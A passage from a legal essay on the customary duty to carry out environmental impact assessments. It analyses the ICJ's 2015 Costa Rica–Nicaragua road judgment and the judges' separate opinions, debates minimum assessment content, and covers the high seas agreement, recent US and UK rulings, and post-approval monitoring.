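A state facing a real emergency could still argue that it may skip an assessment, or postpone one until the emergency is over, since the Court mentioned both possibilities without ruling on either. A government that must build a flood barrier within days would have a much stronger case than Costa Rica had. Bhandari would place a high burden of proof on the state claiming the exemption.

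Costa Rica's last defence was that it had studied the road's effects. It produced an environmental management plan in April 2012, an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" in November 2013 and a follow-up study in January 2015. The Court held that these did not fulfil the duty because they examined damage from stretches of road already built and did not evaluate the risk of future harm. Costa Rica should have assessed that risk before construction, when it could still have changed the road's design.

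### A breach without proven harm

Nicaragua also claimed that the road had caused it significant harm, but the Court rejected this claim. Nicaragua's experts estimated that 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment from the road reached the river each year, while Costa Rica put the figure at 75,000. Costa Rica's main expert estimated the river's total load at 12,678,000 tonnes a year. The road's share was therefore about 0.6 per cent on Costa Rica's figure and just under 2 per cent on Nicaragua's highest figure. The Court adopted 2 per cent as the maximum and declined to infer significant harm from it, particularly since the river's sediment load naturally varies widely.

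A small share of the sediment can still matter if the river cannot absorb any more, as with the phosphorus in *Pulp Mills*. Nicaragua argued that the San Juan had reached this critical level but did not prove it. The only measurements before the Court came from a Nicaraguan government institute, which sampled the river in 2011, before most of the road existed, and again in 2012, during construction. They showed no significant effect from the road, even along its steepest stretch.

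The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that any measurable harmful effect is significant. Nicaragua relied on the International Law Commission's commentary, which says only that a significant effect must be measurable, not that every measurable effect is significant.

Nicaragua's more specific claims also failed for lack of evidence. It said the road's sediment was forcing it to dredge more, but showed no increase in dredging. It said fish were suffering, but nobody had studied whether the river's species were vulnerable to sediment. Costa Rica's own diagnostic study had found localised effects on water quality and small invertebrates in narrow Costa Rican streams, but the Court would not assume the same effects in a river that averages nearly 300 metres across.

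The missing assessment may have made harm harder to prove. When Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had not sampled the river properly, Nicaragua replied that sampling would not help because nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road. An assessment should have recorded that baseline. But Nicaragua controlled the river and could have compared samples from upstream and downstream of the works, as Costa Rica pointed out.

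The Court nevertheless found unanimously that Costa Rica had violated its duty to assess. The two findings are consistent because they concern different times. Whether Costa Rica had to do an assessment depended on the risk at the end of 2010, not on the river's condition in 2015. The standards of proof also differ, as Dugard stresses, since a state must do an assessment if there is a risk of significant harm, whereas a neighbour claiming for the harm itself must prove that it happened. Judge Joan Donoghue (2015) reaches the same result through due diligence in her *Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue*. She says a state can breach its due diligence obligation while planning a project, even if no damage follows. The judges disagreed about whether the duty to assess is a separate rule or part of due diligence.

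### The remedy

Nicaragua asked the Court to order Costa Rica to restore the area as far as possible, pay compensation and carry out no further development there without an assessment. The Court refused these requests by thirteen votes to three and held that its declaration of the breach was the appropriate satisfaction. It refused restoration and compensation because they repair material injury, and Nicaragua had not proved any. It saw no need to order future assessments because it presumed that Costa Rica would comply with the law. Costa Rica still had to assess any further works that carried a risk of significant transboundary harm, and the Court expected it to continue its work to reduce erosion.

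Costa Rica did prove material damage from Nicaragua's unlawful activities on its territory, so Nicaragua had to compensate it. The two countries could not agree on a sum, so the Court set one in 2018 that included $120,000 for environmental damage. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* criticises the reasoning and amount of that environmental award.

A state that skips an assessment therefore risks little more than a finding that it acted unlawfully, unless its neighbour can prove harm, and that is a weak deterrent for a government that badly wants a road. Jutta Brunnée is more hopeful in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, because procedural breaches are easier to prove than harm and holding states to their procedural duties can sometimes prompt them to take better precautions. The case itself gives this view some support. During the hearings, Nicaragua promised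 to study the risk to Costa Rica, and to notify and consult it, before any substantial expansion of the dredging, even though the Court later found the existing programme lawful.

### When the neighbour must hear about the project

Nicaragua also complained that Costa Rica had not notified or consulted it about the road. The Court said it did not need to examine this duty, since Costa Rica had never done the assessment that would have confirmed the risk. Oddly, a state that does no assessment may therefore avoid a finding on notification, even though it would breach the duty to notify if it assessed the project, confirmed the risk and then kept quiet.

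Brunnée finds it unclear whether the Court meant the steps to follow a strict sequence. The Court may have thought the missing assessment already proved a lack of diligence, and so had no need to say more. She thinks a strict sequence is the more plausible reading, because the Court drew on the International Law Commission's articles on prevention, which place notification after assessment.

Donoghue objected that a state may need to notify its neighbour before it can do a reliable assessment. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan or allow Costa Rica to take them, so she doubted that Costa Rica could have adequately studied the road's effect on the river without Nicaragua's help. Access seems to have been an obstacle in practice, since Dugard says that in the dredging dispute the Nicaraguan authorities refused to let Costa Rica's main expert onto the river.

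Donoghue also doubted that the Court had shown its sequence to be customary law. Both countries accepted some duty to notify and consult, but they disagreed about when it arose. Nicaragua said it arose only after an assessment had indicated likely harm, whereas Costa Rica suggested it might arise earlier. Neither offered direct evidence of what states do. The Espoo Convention requires notification before the assessment, so that the affected state can take part, but Donoghue warned against treating a largely European treaty as custom that binds all states. She thought the right time to notify and consult depends on what due diligence requires in each case.

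A state could notify its neighbour once the first step showed that it had to do a full assessment. The neighbour could then supply data and point out sensitive sites while the study was still under way. One can defend the Court's sequence because it spares states from notifying their neighbours about every project that might turn out to be harmless, but a state could screen out most of those projects at the first step.

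Donoghue did not read the judgment as ruling this out, and paragraph 173 supports her. There the Court noted Nicaragua's commitment to co-operate with Costa Rica in assessing any further works on the road. Nicaragua could hardly co-operate if it heard about the works only after Costa Rica had finished its assessment.

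## Is the duty a rule of its own or a part of due diligence?

The judges unanimously found in 2015 that Costa Rica had broken international law by building its road without an assessment, but they disagreed about which rule it had broken. Donoghue thought it had failed to exercise due diligence in preventing harm, while Dugard thought it had broken a separate customary rule that requires an assessment. The choice of rule made no difference to Costa Rica, but it could matter a great deal to a state planning an activity that no state has assessed before.

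The International Court of Justice's wording supports both readings. In paragraph 104, the Court presented assessment as part of what a state must do "to fulfil its obligation to exercise due diligence". When discussing the road, it referred to Costa Rica's "obligation under general international law to perform an environmental impact assessment". Its formal ruling found that Costa Rica had violated "its obligation under general international law by failing to carry out" an assessment. This could mean either that the assessment was itself the obligation or that Costa Rica broke a broader obligation by not carrying one out.

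### Assessment as part of due diligence

Donoghue begins with two competing principles. A state may build roads on its own territory because it has authority there. But it may not ignore how a road affects neighbouring states, which are its equals, although they cannot veto the road. She thinks *Pulp Mills* reconciled the principles by requiring the state of origin to exercise due diligence.

Starting from principles matters when there is little evidence of state practice. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice said that one cannot presume restrictions on a state's independence. Some lawyers conclude from this that a state is free to act wherever the evidence of practice is incomplete or inconsistent. Donoghue rejects this conclusion because it would place no limits on the state of origin, even though its neighbour is equally sovereign.

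But she does not think these principles can produce detailed rules by themselves, and she was "not confident" that practice and *opinio juris* supported a specific duty to assess. A state that went ahead with a risky project without an assessment would still be "hard pressed to explain" its decision.

She also explained, in discussing notification, why a lawsuit is a poor way to find out what states do, and her reasons apply equally to assessment. Neither government had a reason to mention practice that weakened its own claim, and the judges could hardly do the research themselves. To understand American law alone, they would have had to study legislation, extensive regulations, court decisions and statements from several parts of the executive.

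Owada (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Owada*, comes to a similar view by rereading *Pulp Mills*. The Court decided that case under the river treaty, so it did not need to establish a general duty to assess. Owada considers assessment an important element of due diligence, not "a separate and independent obligation standing on its own". He goes further than Donoghue by saying that assessment is "not necessarily" indispensable, whereas she finds it hard to imagine a good reason for skipping it.

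Suppose a government licenses the tannery without an assessment, but makes the company install a closed water-recycling system of a type that has worked well at another plant for twenty years. On Owada's view, the government could argue that it had taken enough care. On Dugard's view, it broke the law if the tannery posed a risk of significant harm across the border. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Court in *Pulp Mills* left the content of an assessment largely to each state. The government could argue that comparing the tannery with the older plant was its assessment, provided it did this before granting the licence.

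### Assessment as a separate customary rule

Dugard, by contrast, sees prevention as the general principle and assessment as one of several specific duties that put it into practice. In his view, due diligence is the standard of care for performing those duties, so a state that does a careless assessment can breach the duty to assess. He points out that the Rio Declaration, the Espoo Convention, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the International Law Commission's articles on prevention all provide for assessment without mentioning due diligence.

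Dugard also offers more evidence of custom than the Court did. In 2001 the Commission wrote that requiring assessments had "become very prevalent". It cited the laws of several developed countries and noted that about 70 developing countries had legislation of some kind. Dugard adds treaties on Antarctica, the sea and shared watercourses, the writings of jurists, and a 2011 advisory opinion in which the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea called the duty customary.

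Much of this evidence has the same weakness as the practice behind *Pulp Mills*, because it consists of states following their own statutes or treaties. Brunnée notes that the 2011 opinion built on *Pulp Mills*, so it adds little. Plakokefalos (2013) also relies on treaties when he argues that the duties of prevention have all become customary.

The best evidence may be the two lawsuits between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Neither state was a party to the Espoo Convention, so each accused the other of breaking general international law by failing to assess environmental impact. Such accusations can help to show *opinio juris*, but there were only two, both governments were trying to win a case, and both relied on what the Court had said in *Pulp Mills*.

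Dugard also prefers a separate rule for a practical reason. He fears that if the duty to assess comes from due diligence, a state can wait until it is in court and then argue that, because no harm has appeared, it never had to take care. He thinks the Court reasoned this way about Nicaragua's dredging. A separate duty applies at a definite time, before the project starts.

Hindsight is a real danger, but a separate rule would not remove it. Donoghue already applies due diligence at the planning stage, so her approach explains just as well why Costa Rica was in breach even though no harm was proven. A separate rule would also require an assessment only where there was a risk, and judges in 2015 could still misjudge the risk that existed in 2006. To avoid hindsight, a court has to judge the risk by what the state knew or could have found out at the time, which it can do under either theory.

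The two theories differ more over exceptions. If custom requires an assessment whenever there is a significant risk, a state can skip it in an emergency only if international law also recognises an exception. Bhandari lists possible pleas, including natural disasters, nuclear disasters, terrorism and internal disturbances, but cites no state practice that would establish them as exceptions. Under due diligence, an emergency is one of the circumstances that determine how much care is reasonable. A government with two days to build a flood barrier could ask an engineer to check the likely effects downstream and leave a fuller study until later. But a government with a much weaker excuse, such as Costa Rica's, can make the same argument, and its neighbour won't know whether the argument succeeds until a court rules.

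### Assessment as a general principle

The Court's Statute lists general principles of law as a source of international law alongside treaties and custom. Lawyers often look for these principles in rules that national legal systems share, such as the rule that a court will not reopen a case it has finally decided. Assessment looks like a good candidate because most countries require it, and treating it as a general principle would avoid the problem of proving *opinio juris*.

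Bhandari ends his opinion by calling assessment "a general principle of international law applicable to all nation States", but he may not have meant "general principle" in the technical sense of a source of law. He does not compare national laws to prove the principle, and elsewhere he says only that the duty arises under general international law. He uses the phrase to support his call for a worldwide convention on assessment.

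Cançado Trindade (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, says that the growing emphasis on prevention brings international law "particularly close to general principles of law". He does not call the duty to assess such a principle, and most of his opinion concerns the Court's interim orders. But he argues that the duty rests on precaution as well as prevention. In his account, prevention deals with risks that people can assess objectively, while precaution deals with uncertain risks, including those of irreversible harm. If both support the duty, a government cannot cite scientific uncertainty as a reason not to study a danger.

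Dugard did not want to base the duty on general principles, because it is unclear whether one state can sue another for breaching one. Most of them concern evidence or procedure, or serve as a defence. In the *Factory at Chorzów* case of 1928, the Court's predecessor did recognise a principle that a state must make reparation for a breach, but that obligation arises only once the state has broken some other rule. A further problem is that national assessment laws mainly set out what a country's own officials must study before they approve a project. Deriving a duty towards a neighbouring state from those laws requires another argument.

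### Procedure and substance

The disagreement about the source of the duty is part of a wider one about how procedural duties, such as assessment and notification, relate to the duty to prevent harm. Brunnée had long assumed that procedural duties were part of the duty to prevent harm and also independent of it, so a state could break two rules by skipping one assessment. The 2015 judgment did not fit that view. As she reads it, the Court treats the duty to take careful steps against harm as a set of separate procedural obligations, and the duty not to cause harm through carelessness as the substantive rule, which a state can break only if harm occurs.

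Donoghue found the division unhelpful. In her view, a state breaks the same rule whether it is careless in planning a project or in carrying it out. If the carelessness causes harm, the state must also make reparation.

Suppose the tannery opens without an assessment and chromium kills fish downstream. The neighbour could claim for the fish under either approach, and the missing assessment would help show that the state of origin had been careless. If the water stays clean, the state of origin has broken only a procedural duty under the Court's 2015 approach, but under Donoghue's approach it has failed in its duty to prevent harm. That failure gives the neighbour a stronger basis for demanding precautions now.

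The Court moved closer to her view in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the Court described the duty to prevent harm as having both substantive and procedural elements, and said that a state can breach the duty without causing harm. She infers that a state could breach the duty just by failing to assess the risks. This weakens the case for a strict division between procedure and substance. Dugard could still be right, because assessment could be part of the duty to prevent harm and also have become a rule of its own.

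### Assessment as cooperation

Another legal scholar, John Knox, has argued that assessment is hard to reconcile with a rule about preventing harm because it is procedural. Officials may still approve a harmful project after assessing it, which would be odd if the only aim were to prevent harm.

Neil Craik argues that the Court's account is incomplete, because states also have a duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. Viewed only as a way to prevent harm, assessment looks like a technical study that the state of origin can finish alone before it tells anyone. But if assessment is also a form of cooperation, the neighbouring state should be able to contribute what it knows and raise its concerns while the project can still change. The state of origin may still go ahead, but it has to take the neighbour's interests into account.

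Craik's account fits the facts of 2015 better than the Court's strict sequence does, since Costa Rica could not sample the river without Nicaragua's permission. It also gained some support from the climate opinion, where the Court named a customary duty to cooperate alongside the duty to prevent significant harm, as the University of Auckland explains. But cooperation cannot replace prevention as the basis of the duty to assess, because a government could cooperate by sharing the information it already has, while an assessment requires it to find out what it does not know. That requirement comes from the duty to prevent harm, and cooperation helps to explain why the neighbour should take part.

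### How the duty could reach a new activity

Suppose a state plans to cool its climate by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and scientists warn that this could reduce rainfall in a neighboring country. Few if any governments have assessed such a project, so there is no established practice of doing so.

On Dugard's theory, the customary rule covers only what state practice and *opinio juris* support, so its scope largely depends on how one describes the practice. If states have accepted a duty to assess any activity that risks significant transboundary harm, the rule already covers the spraying. The Court's 2015 statement that the duty "applies generally" supports this description. If states have accepted only a duty to assess factories, dams and roads, someone would have to show that they have extended it to the atmosphere. A government that opposed the broader description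 could point out that the Court cited no practice when it extended the duty beyond industrial projects.

Due diligence avoids this problem because the duty depends on the risk. The neighbour would have to show that the spraying threatens a kind of harm that states must already prevent, and that a careful state would study the danger first, but it would not need a history of similar assessments. Brunnée notes in her account of the climate opinion that the required care can also increase with new scientific or technological knowledge. Where the possible harm is serious or irreversible, plausible signs of a risk are enough to require action. A state that had always opposed a specific duty to assess would gain little from its objection, because it would still have to prevent harm to its neighbours.

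Treating the duty as part of due diligence also has a limit, because a standard of care cannot create a duty to prevent a new kind of harm. As Bhandari explains, the International Law Commission's articles cover physical harm to people, property or the environment. Lost rainfall qualifies, but the ruin of a neighbour's banks by a new financial product probably would not, even if a prudent government would have studied the product carefully. One therefore has to ask what kind of harm a new technology, including an AI model, could do in another state before asking whether a careful government would assess it.

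It is also harder for states to know in advance what due diligence requires than what a specific rule requires. A government deciding whether to allow the spraying would have to predict what a court would later consider reasonable, and under Owada's version it could argue that other precautions were enough. Donoghue also left ultrahazardous activities out of her analysis, so her opinion does not settle what the law requires for the most dangerous technologies. But if states began to assess these projects because they believed due diligence required it, and protested when others did not, their conduct could in time create a specific customary rule.

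## Who decides what an assessment must contain?

The main guidance on what an assessment must contain is one sentence in paragraph 205 of the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), which leaves the specific content to each state's legislation or its authorisation process for the project. Some lawyers read this sentence as a *renvoi*, meaning that international law refers the question to national law. If they are right, a government could satisfy international law with a five-page study of a chemical works, as long as its own statute required no more.

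### Is there a binding minimum?

Bhandari accepted that *Pulp Mills* had let states determine the content and procedure of assessments through their domestic law, though he regretted it. He found that the Rio Declaration calls for assessments without describing them, and that the Convention on Biological Diversity does not explain what its own requirement involves in practice. He concluded that one could "plausibly" argue that international law sets no binding minimum standards for assessments.

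Donoghue thought the 2015 judgment had ruled out a renvoi to domestic law, because the Court said in paragraph 104 that the content of an assessment should depend on "the specific circumstances of each case". On her reading, the Court declined to prescribe details and left states room to differ, as long as they exercise due diligence in preventing harm. A state may use its own law to decide what an assessment contains, but following that law does not prove that the assessment was good enough.

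The International Court of Justice's 2015 judgment in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* only partly supports her. Immediately after the sentence she relied on, the Court quoted with approval the *Pulp Mills* sentence about domestic legislation. In paragraph 157 it then explained that "this reference to domestic law" does not cover whether to do an assessment, which suggests that it does cover what the assessment must contain. Costa Rica had used the renvoi argument to claim an exemption from assessing its road, so the Court did not need to decide how far national law controls an assessment's content. Grant, Kent and Trinidad, in *Better Late Than Never*, read the judgment as repeating that national law determines the content, subject to the circumstances of each case.

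Dugard calls the renvoi reading "incorrect". He accepts that national law may determine the responsible authority and the study's format, duration and procedures. But he thinks a study counts as an environmental impact assessment only if it relates the risk to the harm that could follow and evaluates possible harm across the border, including harm to people, property and the other state's environment. He takes these requirements from the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on prevention. The commentary is awkward support, because the Commission repeatedly denied that it was specifying the content of an assessment. Grant and colleagues nevertheless think the commentary gives much more than a bare sketch of that content.

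These readings differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Paragraph 205 refers to national law for the content of an assessment, but it attaches conditions, including due diligence in the assessment, so states do not have complete freedom. Even Uruguay conceded that an assessment had to cover harmful effects across the border. Donoghue's conclusion therefore seems right, but the conditions in *Pulp Mills* support it better than the sentence she chose from 2015.

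### What the Court has fixed

A state cannot use its national law to decide whether an assessment is necessary, and it must complete the assessment before the project starts. Beyond that, the main limit on the state is that it must conduct the study with due diligence.

Suppose the tannery's consultants sample the river once, in the rainy season, because national regulations require one sample and do not specify a month. Their study complies with national law but misses the dry months, when the risk to fish is greatest. The state of origin could not defend the study by citing its regulations, because a careful government would have wanted to know about the dry months.

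Dugard finds several other rules in the 2015 judgment, but nearly all of them concern when a state must assess or who must prove what, so they give a government much less guidance on what to include in the assessment.

### The proposed minimum contents

The Court overlooked an obvious source of minimum contents in *Pulp Mills*. It said in paragraph 205 that the UN Environment Programme's Goals and Principles gave no indication of an assessment's "minimum core components", and cited Principle 5, on how detailed a study should be. Five paragraphs later, the International Court of Justice itself quoted part of Principle 4 as something that an assessment should include "at a minimum". Principle 4 is a list of minimum contents. It has eight items:

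1. a description of the proposed activity;
2. a description of the environment it may affect, with the information needed to assess the effects;
3. a description of practical alternatives, as appropriate;
4. an assessment of the likely or potential effects of the activity and its alternatives, including indirect, cumulative and long-term effects;
5. the measures available to reduce the harm, and an assessment of those measures;
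6. any gaps in knowledge and uncertainties;
7. an indication of whether the activity is likely to affect another state or an area beyond national jurisdiction;
8. a brief summary in non-technical language.

The list is not binding, so the Court could still have declined to enforce it. But one of the Court's reasons for leaving an assessment's content to each state, that no minimum existed, was wrong.

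Bhandari thought every assessment should meet a minimum standard, and offered this list as a starting point. He said the standards would apply where no domestic legislation guides the assessment. Read literally, that would bind a state with no statute but excuse a state with a weak one, which he is very unlikely to have intended. At the end of his opinion he proposed putting the standards into a worldwide convention, where they would bind every party whatever its own law required.

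Appendix II of the Espoo Convention also requires the study to state the purpose of the project and, where appropriate, consider the alternative of doing nothing. The study must disclose the methods, assumptions and data behind its predictions and, where appropriate, outline how monitoring will work. Of these requirements, disclosure matters most to a neighbouring state. In the tannery example, the consultants predicted 0.02 milligrams of chromium per litre by assuming a dry-season flow of 990 litres a second. If they had used an average flow five times as high, they would have predicted about 0.004. Scientists in the neighbouring state could not tell why the figure was lower unless the study disclosed the flow.

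Bhandari admired the Espoo Convention but thought some of its obligations were too burdensome to impose on every country. He also acknowledged the criticism that its drafters had relied on the laws of highly developed states, which makes other states less likely to join.

Bhandari was more willing to borrow the convention's list of activities that always need an assessment when a state plans them near a border. Many of the 22 categories he reproduces have numerical thresholds. For example, the list covers pulp and paper mills that make at least 200 tonnes a day, airports with runways longer than 2,100 metres, and farms with more than 85,000 broiler chickens. It would have covered the Botnia mill, which could make about a million tonnes of pulp a year. It does not mention tanneries, but Bhandari would also require an assessment for industries that produce dangerous effluents, which would probably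 include the tannery. Officials would still have to judge whether its effluent was dangerous, which is the kind of judgment he wanted to constrain.

### Do states already agree on the contents?

A common minimum could bind states without a new treaty if it were already customary law. Most national laws share the same basic steps, from screening to follow-up, and Neil Craik finds their structure "remarkably similar" across institutions. But Grant and colleagues found much less agreement about what the study itself must contain. Governments use a growing range of techniques, including separate assessments of health and biodiversity, and their requirements are becoming more complex and context-dependent. McIntyre asks why the practice that created the duty did not also supply its minimum content. Part of the answer is that the practice is fairly uniform on procedure but not on substance.

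The similarity is also weaker evidence of custom because of how it arose. Ann Hironaka, a sociologist, argues that states adopt standard packages because designing a programme around their own ecosystems would be slow and expensive. Tseming Yang, a law professor, describes "legal transplantation", in which development agencies, campaigning groups and academics promote environmental impact assessment as part of law reform. Neither explanation suggests that governments believed international law required each item in the model they copied.

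Public consultation is the element most likely to become binding. Alan Boyle, a specialist in international environmental law, wrote that the Court's failure to recognise this requirement was the only surprise in the *Pulp Mills* judgment. He thought Argentina could have persuaded the Court with a better argument. Grant and colleagues expect courts to recognise the requirement eventually, at least where many people live in the area at risk. They also stress that consultation is useful only if people have time to understand the information and respond before the project takes shape.

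The duty to compare alternatives is harder to define. Grant and colleagues ask whether a state can make the comparison alone. The government licensing the tannery knows what each possible site would cost, but perhaps only the neighbouring state knows where its fish spawn, and therefore which site would do the least harm.

Due diligence can support part of the UN Environment Programme's list without a survey of state practice. A government cannot take reasonable care to protect its neighbour unless it knows what the project is, what environment it could affect, how it could cause harm, what would reduce that harm and where the information is unreliable. A non-technical summary is good practice, but a state could prevent harm without one. The need to consider alternatives depends on the project, since comparing sites may be essential for a new factory but pointless for repairs to an existing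 dam.

### The high seas agreement

The UN agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, in force since January 2026, shows how much states will accept in a treaty. It covers the high seas and the deep seabed. The Centre for International Law's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2023) reproduces the text that states adopted in New York on 19 June 2023. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea already obliged its parties to assess activities that might seriously harm the marine environment, but only "as far as practicable", and did not list what an assessment should contain.

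The new agreement has two thresholds. According to a fact sheet from SPREP, the intergovernmental environment programme of the Pacific region, a state must screen a planned activity that may have "more than a minor or transitory effect", or whose effects are unknown or poorly understood. The state must do a full assessment if the screening shows that the activity could cause serious pollution or other major damage to the sea. The lower threshold means that a state cannot skip screening because it does not know what the effects will be. Under the customary rule, a government might argue that an activity with unknown effects has no known risk.

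After screening, the state must set the scope of the study, evaluate the impacts, identify ways to prevent or reduce them, consult the public and publish a report. Article 33 sets the report's minimum contents, which overlap heavily with the UN Environment Programme's list but also include a baseline study, an account of the public consultation and a plan for follow-up. If a state decides at screening that no full assessment is necessary, it must publish that decision, and another party can register its concerns with the agreement's scientific body.

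Under Article 34, the state that controls the activity still decides alone whether to authorise it, but may do so only if it has determined that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant adverse impacts. The scientific body can comment and make recommendations, but it cannot veto the activity. During the negotiations, some states wanted an international body to have a say in the decision.

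If an activity takes place in a state's own waters but may harm the high seas, the state can assess it under its national process instead of the agreement's, provided it shares the reports and monitors the activity. The agreement also allows a state to rely on an equivalent assessment under another treaty or organisation. Wang and Li (2025) note that major fishing nations prefer existing regional frameworks because they want to avoid duplicate assessments and extra costs.

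The agreement binds only its parties and does not govern a factory's effects on a river across the border. It is still useful evidence in the dispute about content, because states from very different regions agreed on a list of minimum contents. This undercuts the argument that assessments vary too much for any common list. But the states had to write that list into a treaty, and they would not give up the decision itself.

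### What happens when national law changes

If national law sets what an assessment must contain, a government can change its international duty by changing its own rules. A recent example comes from the United States, where the practice began. From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an office that advises the president, issued regulations on how all federal agencies should carry out studies under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In November 2024 a federal appeals court panel concluded that the council had no power to issue binding rules. President Trump directed the council in January 2025 to propose withdrawing the regulations, and the withdrawal took effect that April.

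Agencies now follow their own procedures under the Act. The Act still requires them to study reasonably foreseeable effects and a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action. The council's regulations had also required agencies to publish a draft of a full study for public comment, which the Act does not require. Congress had already amended the Act in 2023 to limit most full studies to 150 pages, excluding citations and appendices.

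A month after the withdrawal, the US Supreme Court narrowed what courts can demand of a study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court set the approval aside, partly because it found that the board had not sufficiently examined the effects of the extra drilling the railway would encourage, or of refining the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the railway, and that judges must give agencies substantial deference on how far a study should go. It added that a deficient study does not necessarily invalidate the approval.

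All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but three of them gave a narrower reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three that the board had no authority to reject the railway over what others might do with the oil, so it had no reason to study those effects.

The UK Supreme Court had reached a very different result a year earlier. In *R (Finch) v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the council had approved twenty years of oil production at Horse Hill in southern England. The developer's study counted the greenhouse gases the site itself would release, roughly 140,000 tonnes, but left out the emissions from burning the oil. The site was expected to yield about 3.3 million tonnes of oil, and burning a tonne of crude releases about 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the study had omitted more than 10 million tonnes. The court held by three votes to two that the approval was unlawful.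 Everyone agreed that the oil would inevitably be refined and burned, so the majority treated the resulting emissions as an effect of extracting it. Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that the law required a study of the project's own effects and that emissions from burning the oil elsewhere were too remote.

Differences between the two cases explain part of the contrast. The American board was licensing a railway, and other authorities would regulate the wells and refineries, whereas the English council was licensing the extraction itself. The statutes also differ. But American and English authorities could diverge in the same way over harm to a neighbouring state. Suppose the tannery will send its chromium sludge to another company's incinerator beside the border. An American agency might treat the incinerator as a separate project and leave it out of the assessment. An English authority would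 have to ask whether burning the sludge was an inevitable result of running the tannery.

On the renvoi reading, both approaches would satisfy international law because national law permits them. If due diligence sets the limit, a state must include the incinerator whenever a careful government would see that licensing the tannery could lead to significant harm in the neighbouring state. The Court leaned towards this broader view in its 2025 climate opinion, which mentions that an assessment of an individual activity may have to cover downstream effects.

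### How a court could find an assessment inadequate

The International Court of Justice has not yet found inadequate content in an assessment that a state completed before starting work. In *Pulp Mills* it rejected Argentina's specific complaints about the study. In 2015 it found that Costa Rica had done its studies too late, so it did not have to decide whether they were otherwise adequate.

The easiest case for finding an assessment inadequate would be a study that ignores effects across the border, as Dugard thought Nicaragua's dredging study did. The Court did not decide the issue because it found no significant risk. If there had been one, the study's omission of Costa Rica's wetland would have been hard to defend, since the duty exists to protect the neighbour, unless international law leaves the content of an assessment entirely to domestic law (a complete renvoi).

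A court can also hold a state to its own standards. In the *South China Sea* arbitration (2016), between the Philippines and China, the tribunal considered whether China had assessed the effects of building artificial islands on coral reefs. It compared the Chinese documents it could find with China's own 2002 assessment law and with studies for other construction projects, and found that the documents fell short. The tribunal did not conclude that China had failed to prepare an assessment, because Chinese officials said that one existed. Instead, it found that China had breached the 1982 convention by not communicating any assessment. A court could still use the same comparison in a dispute about content. Relying on national law can then count against a government, which can hardly call its own statutory requirements unreasonable.

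This method fails when the national law is weak, and the neighbour then has to show that the study was careless. The neighbour could call experts to testify that a competent hydrologist would have sampled the tannery's river in the dry season, and that this would have cost little and revealed a significant risk. The judges could accept that argument without a rule of international law about sampling, but they would have to be willing to assess the science, which they were reluctant to do in *Pulp Mills*. The neighbour would also normally bear the burden of proof.

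Failing to ask a neighbour for what it knows could be further evidence of carelessness, as Donoghue's point about access to the San Juan suggests. If a state guessed at river data it could have requested, its assessment lacks something a careful government would have tried to obtain. If the state asked and the neighbour refused, the neighbour would have weak grounds to complain about the gap.

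## What does the duty require once the activity has begun?

A state that has approved a project must keep monitoring its effects, because the International Court of Justice treats the duty to assess as continuing. The Court has said very little about how states should monitor. The fullest record of what monitoring can achieve comes from the River Uruguay. Argentina and Uruguay began joint sampling there in 2011, at the mill they had fought over in court.

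### The scope of monitoring

In *Pulp Mills* the Court required monitoring once a project starts operating and, "where necessary", throughout the life of the project. This most naturally means that a state may cut monitoring back when the risk has gone, but may not skip it from the start. Chromium from the tannery could remain in the riverbed long after the plant closes, and nobody has decided whether the "life of the project" includes those years.

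Grant and colleagues note that judges have given little guidance on what continuous monitoring involves. How often a state must measure therefore depends on due diligence, which in turn depends on the kind of harm the state should expect. Suppose inspectors visit the tannery on twelve random days a year. The chance that a one-day spill coincides with a visit is 12 in 365, or about 3 per cent. If there are ten such spills in a year, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 12/365)¹⁰, or about 28 per cent. Twelve visits would be ample for tracking a slow build-up in the riverbed, but a government that relied on them to detect short spills would find it hard to show due diligence.

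A state may leave the monitoring to a company, but the state remains responsible for it. The *Pulp Mills* judgment required Uruguay to continue monitoring the mill and to make sure that its operator, Botnia, obeyed Uruguayan rules and the standards of CARU, the joint river commission. Both countries also had to let CARU monitor the river and the mill's effects on it. These obligations came from the 1975 river treaty. Without such a treaty, a downstream state has no joint commission, and custom does not clearly entitle it to take samples inside its neighbour's factory.

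Grant and colleagues argue that a state should share monitoring results just as it shares the original assessment, because its neighbour still needs information to negotiate after the project opens. In January 2021, for example, a monitoring group reported that Chinese dam operations had lowered the Mekong by more than a metre in under 48 hours, without notice to the countries downstream. Those countries could not have learned of this drop from an assessment completed before the dams were built.

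The argument for sharing results is stronger than the legal authority for it. Grant and colleagues write that withholding information during a project has been held to be a breach. The only case they cite is the dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over the MOX nuclear fuel plant, and by their own account the tribunal found that the United Kingdom had met a duty to supply data on radioactive waste. A 2003 order by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is better support. It required Malaysia and Singapore to exchange information regularly on Singapore's land reclamation works and to assess the risks. But an interim order between two parties to a treaty is weak evidence of a customary rule.

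### What a late assessment is worth

The duty continues after work begins, but it also requires an assessment beforehand. In 2015, the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica's studies of a road came too late to satisfy the duty because the road was already partly built.

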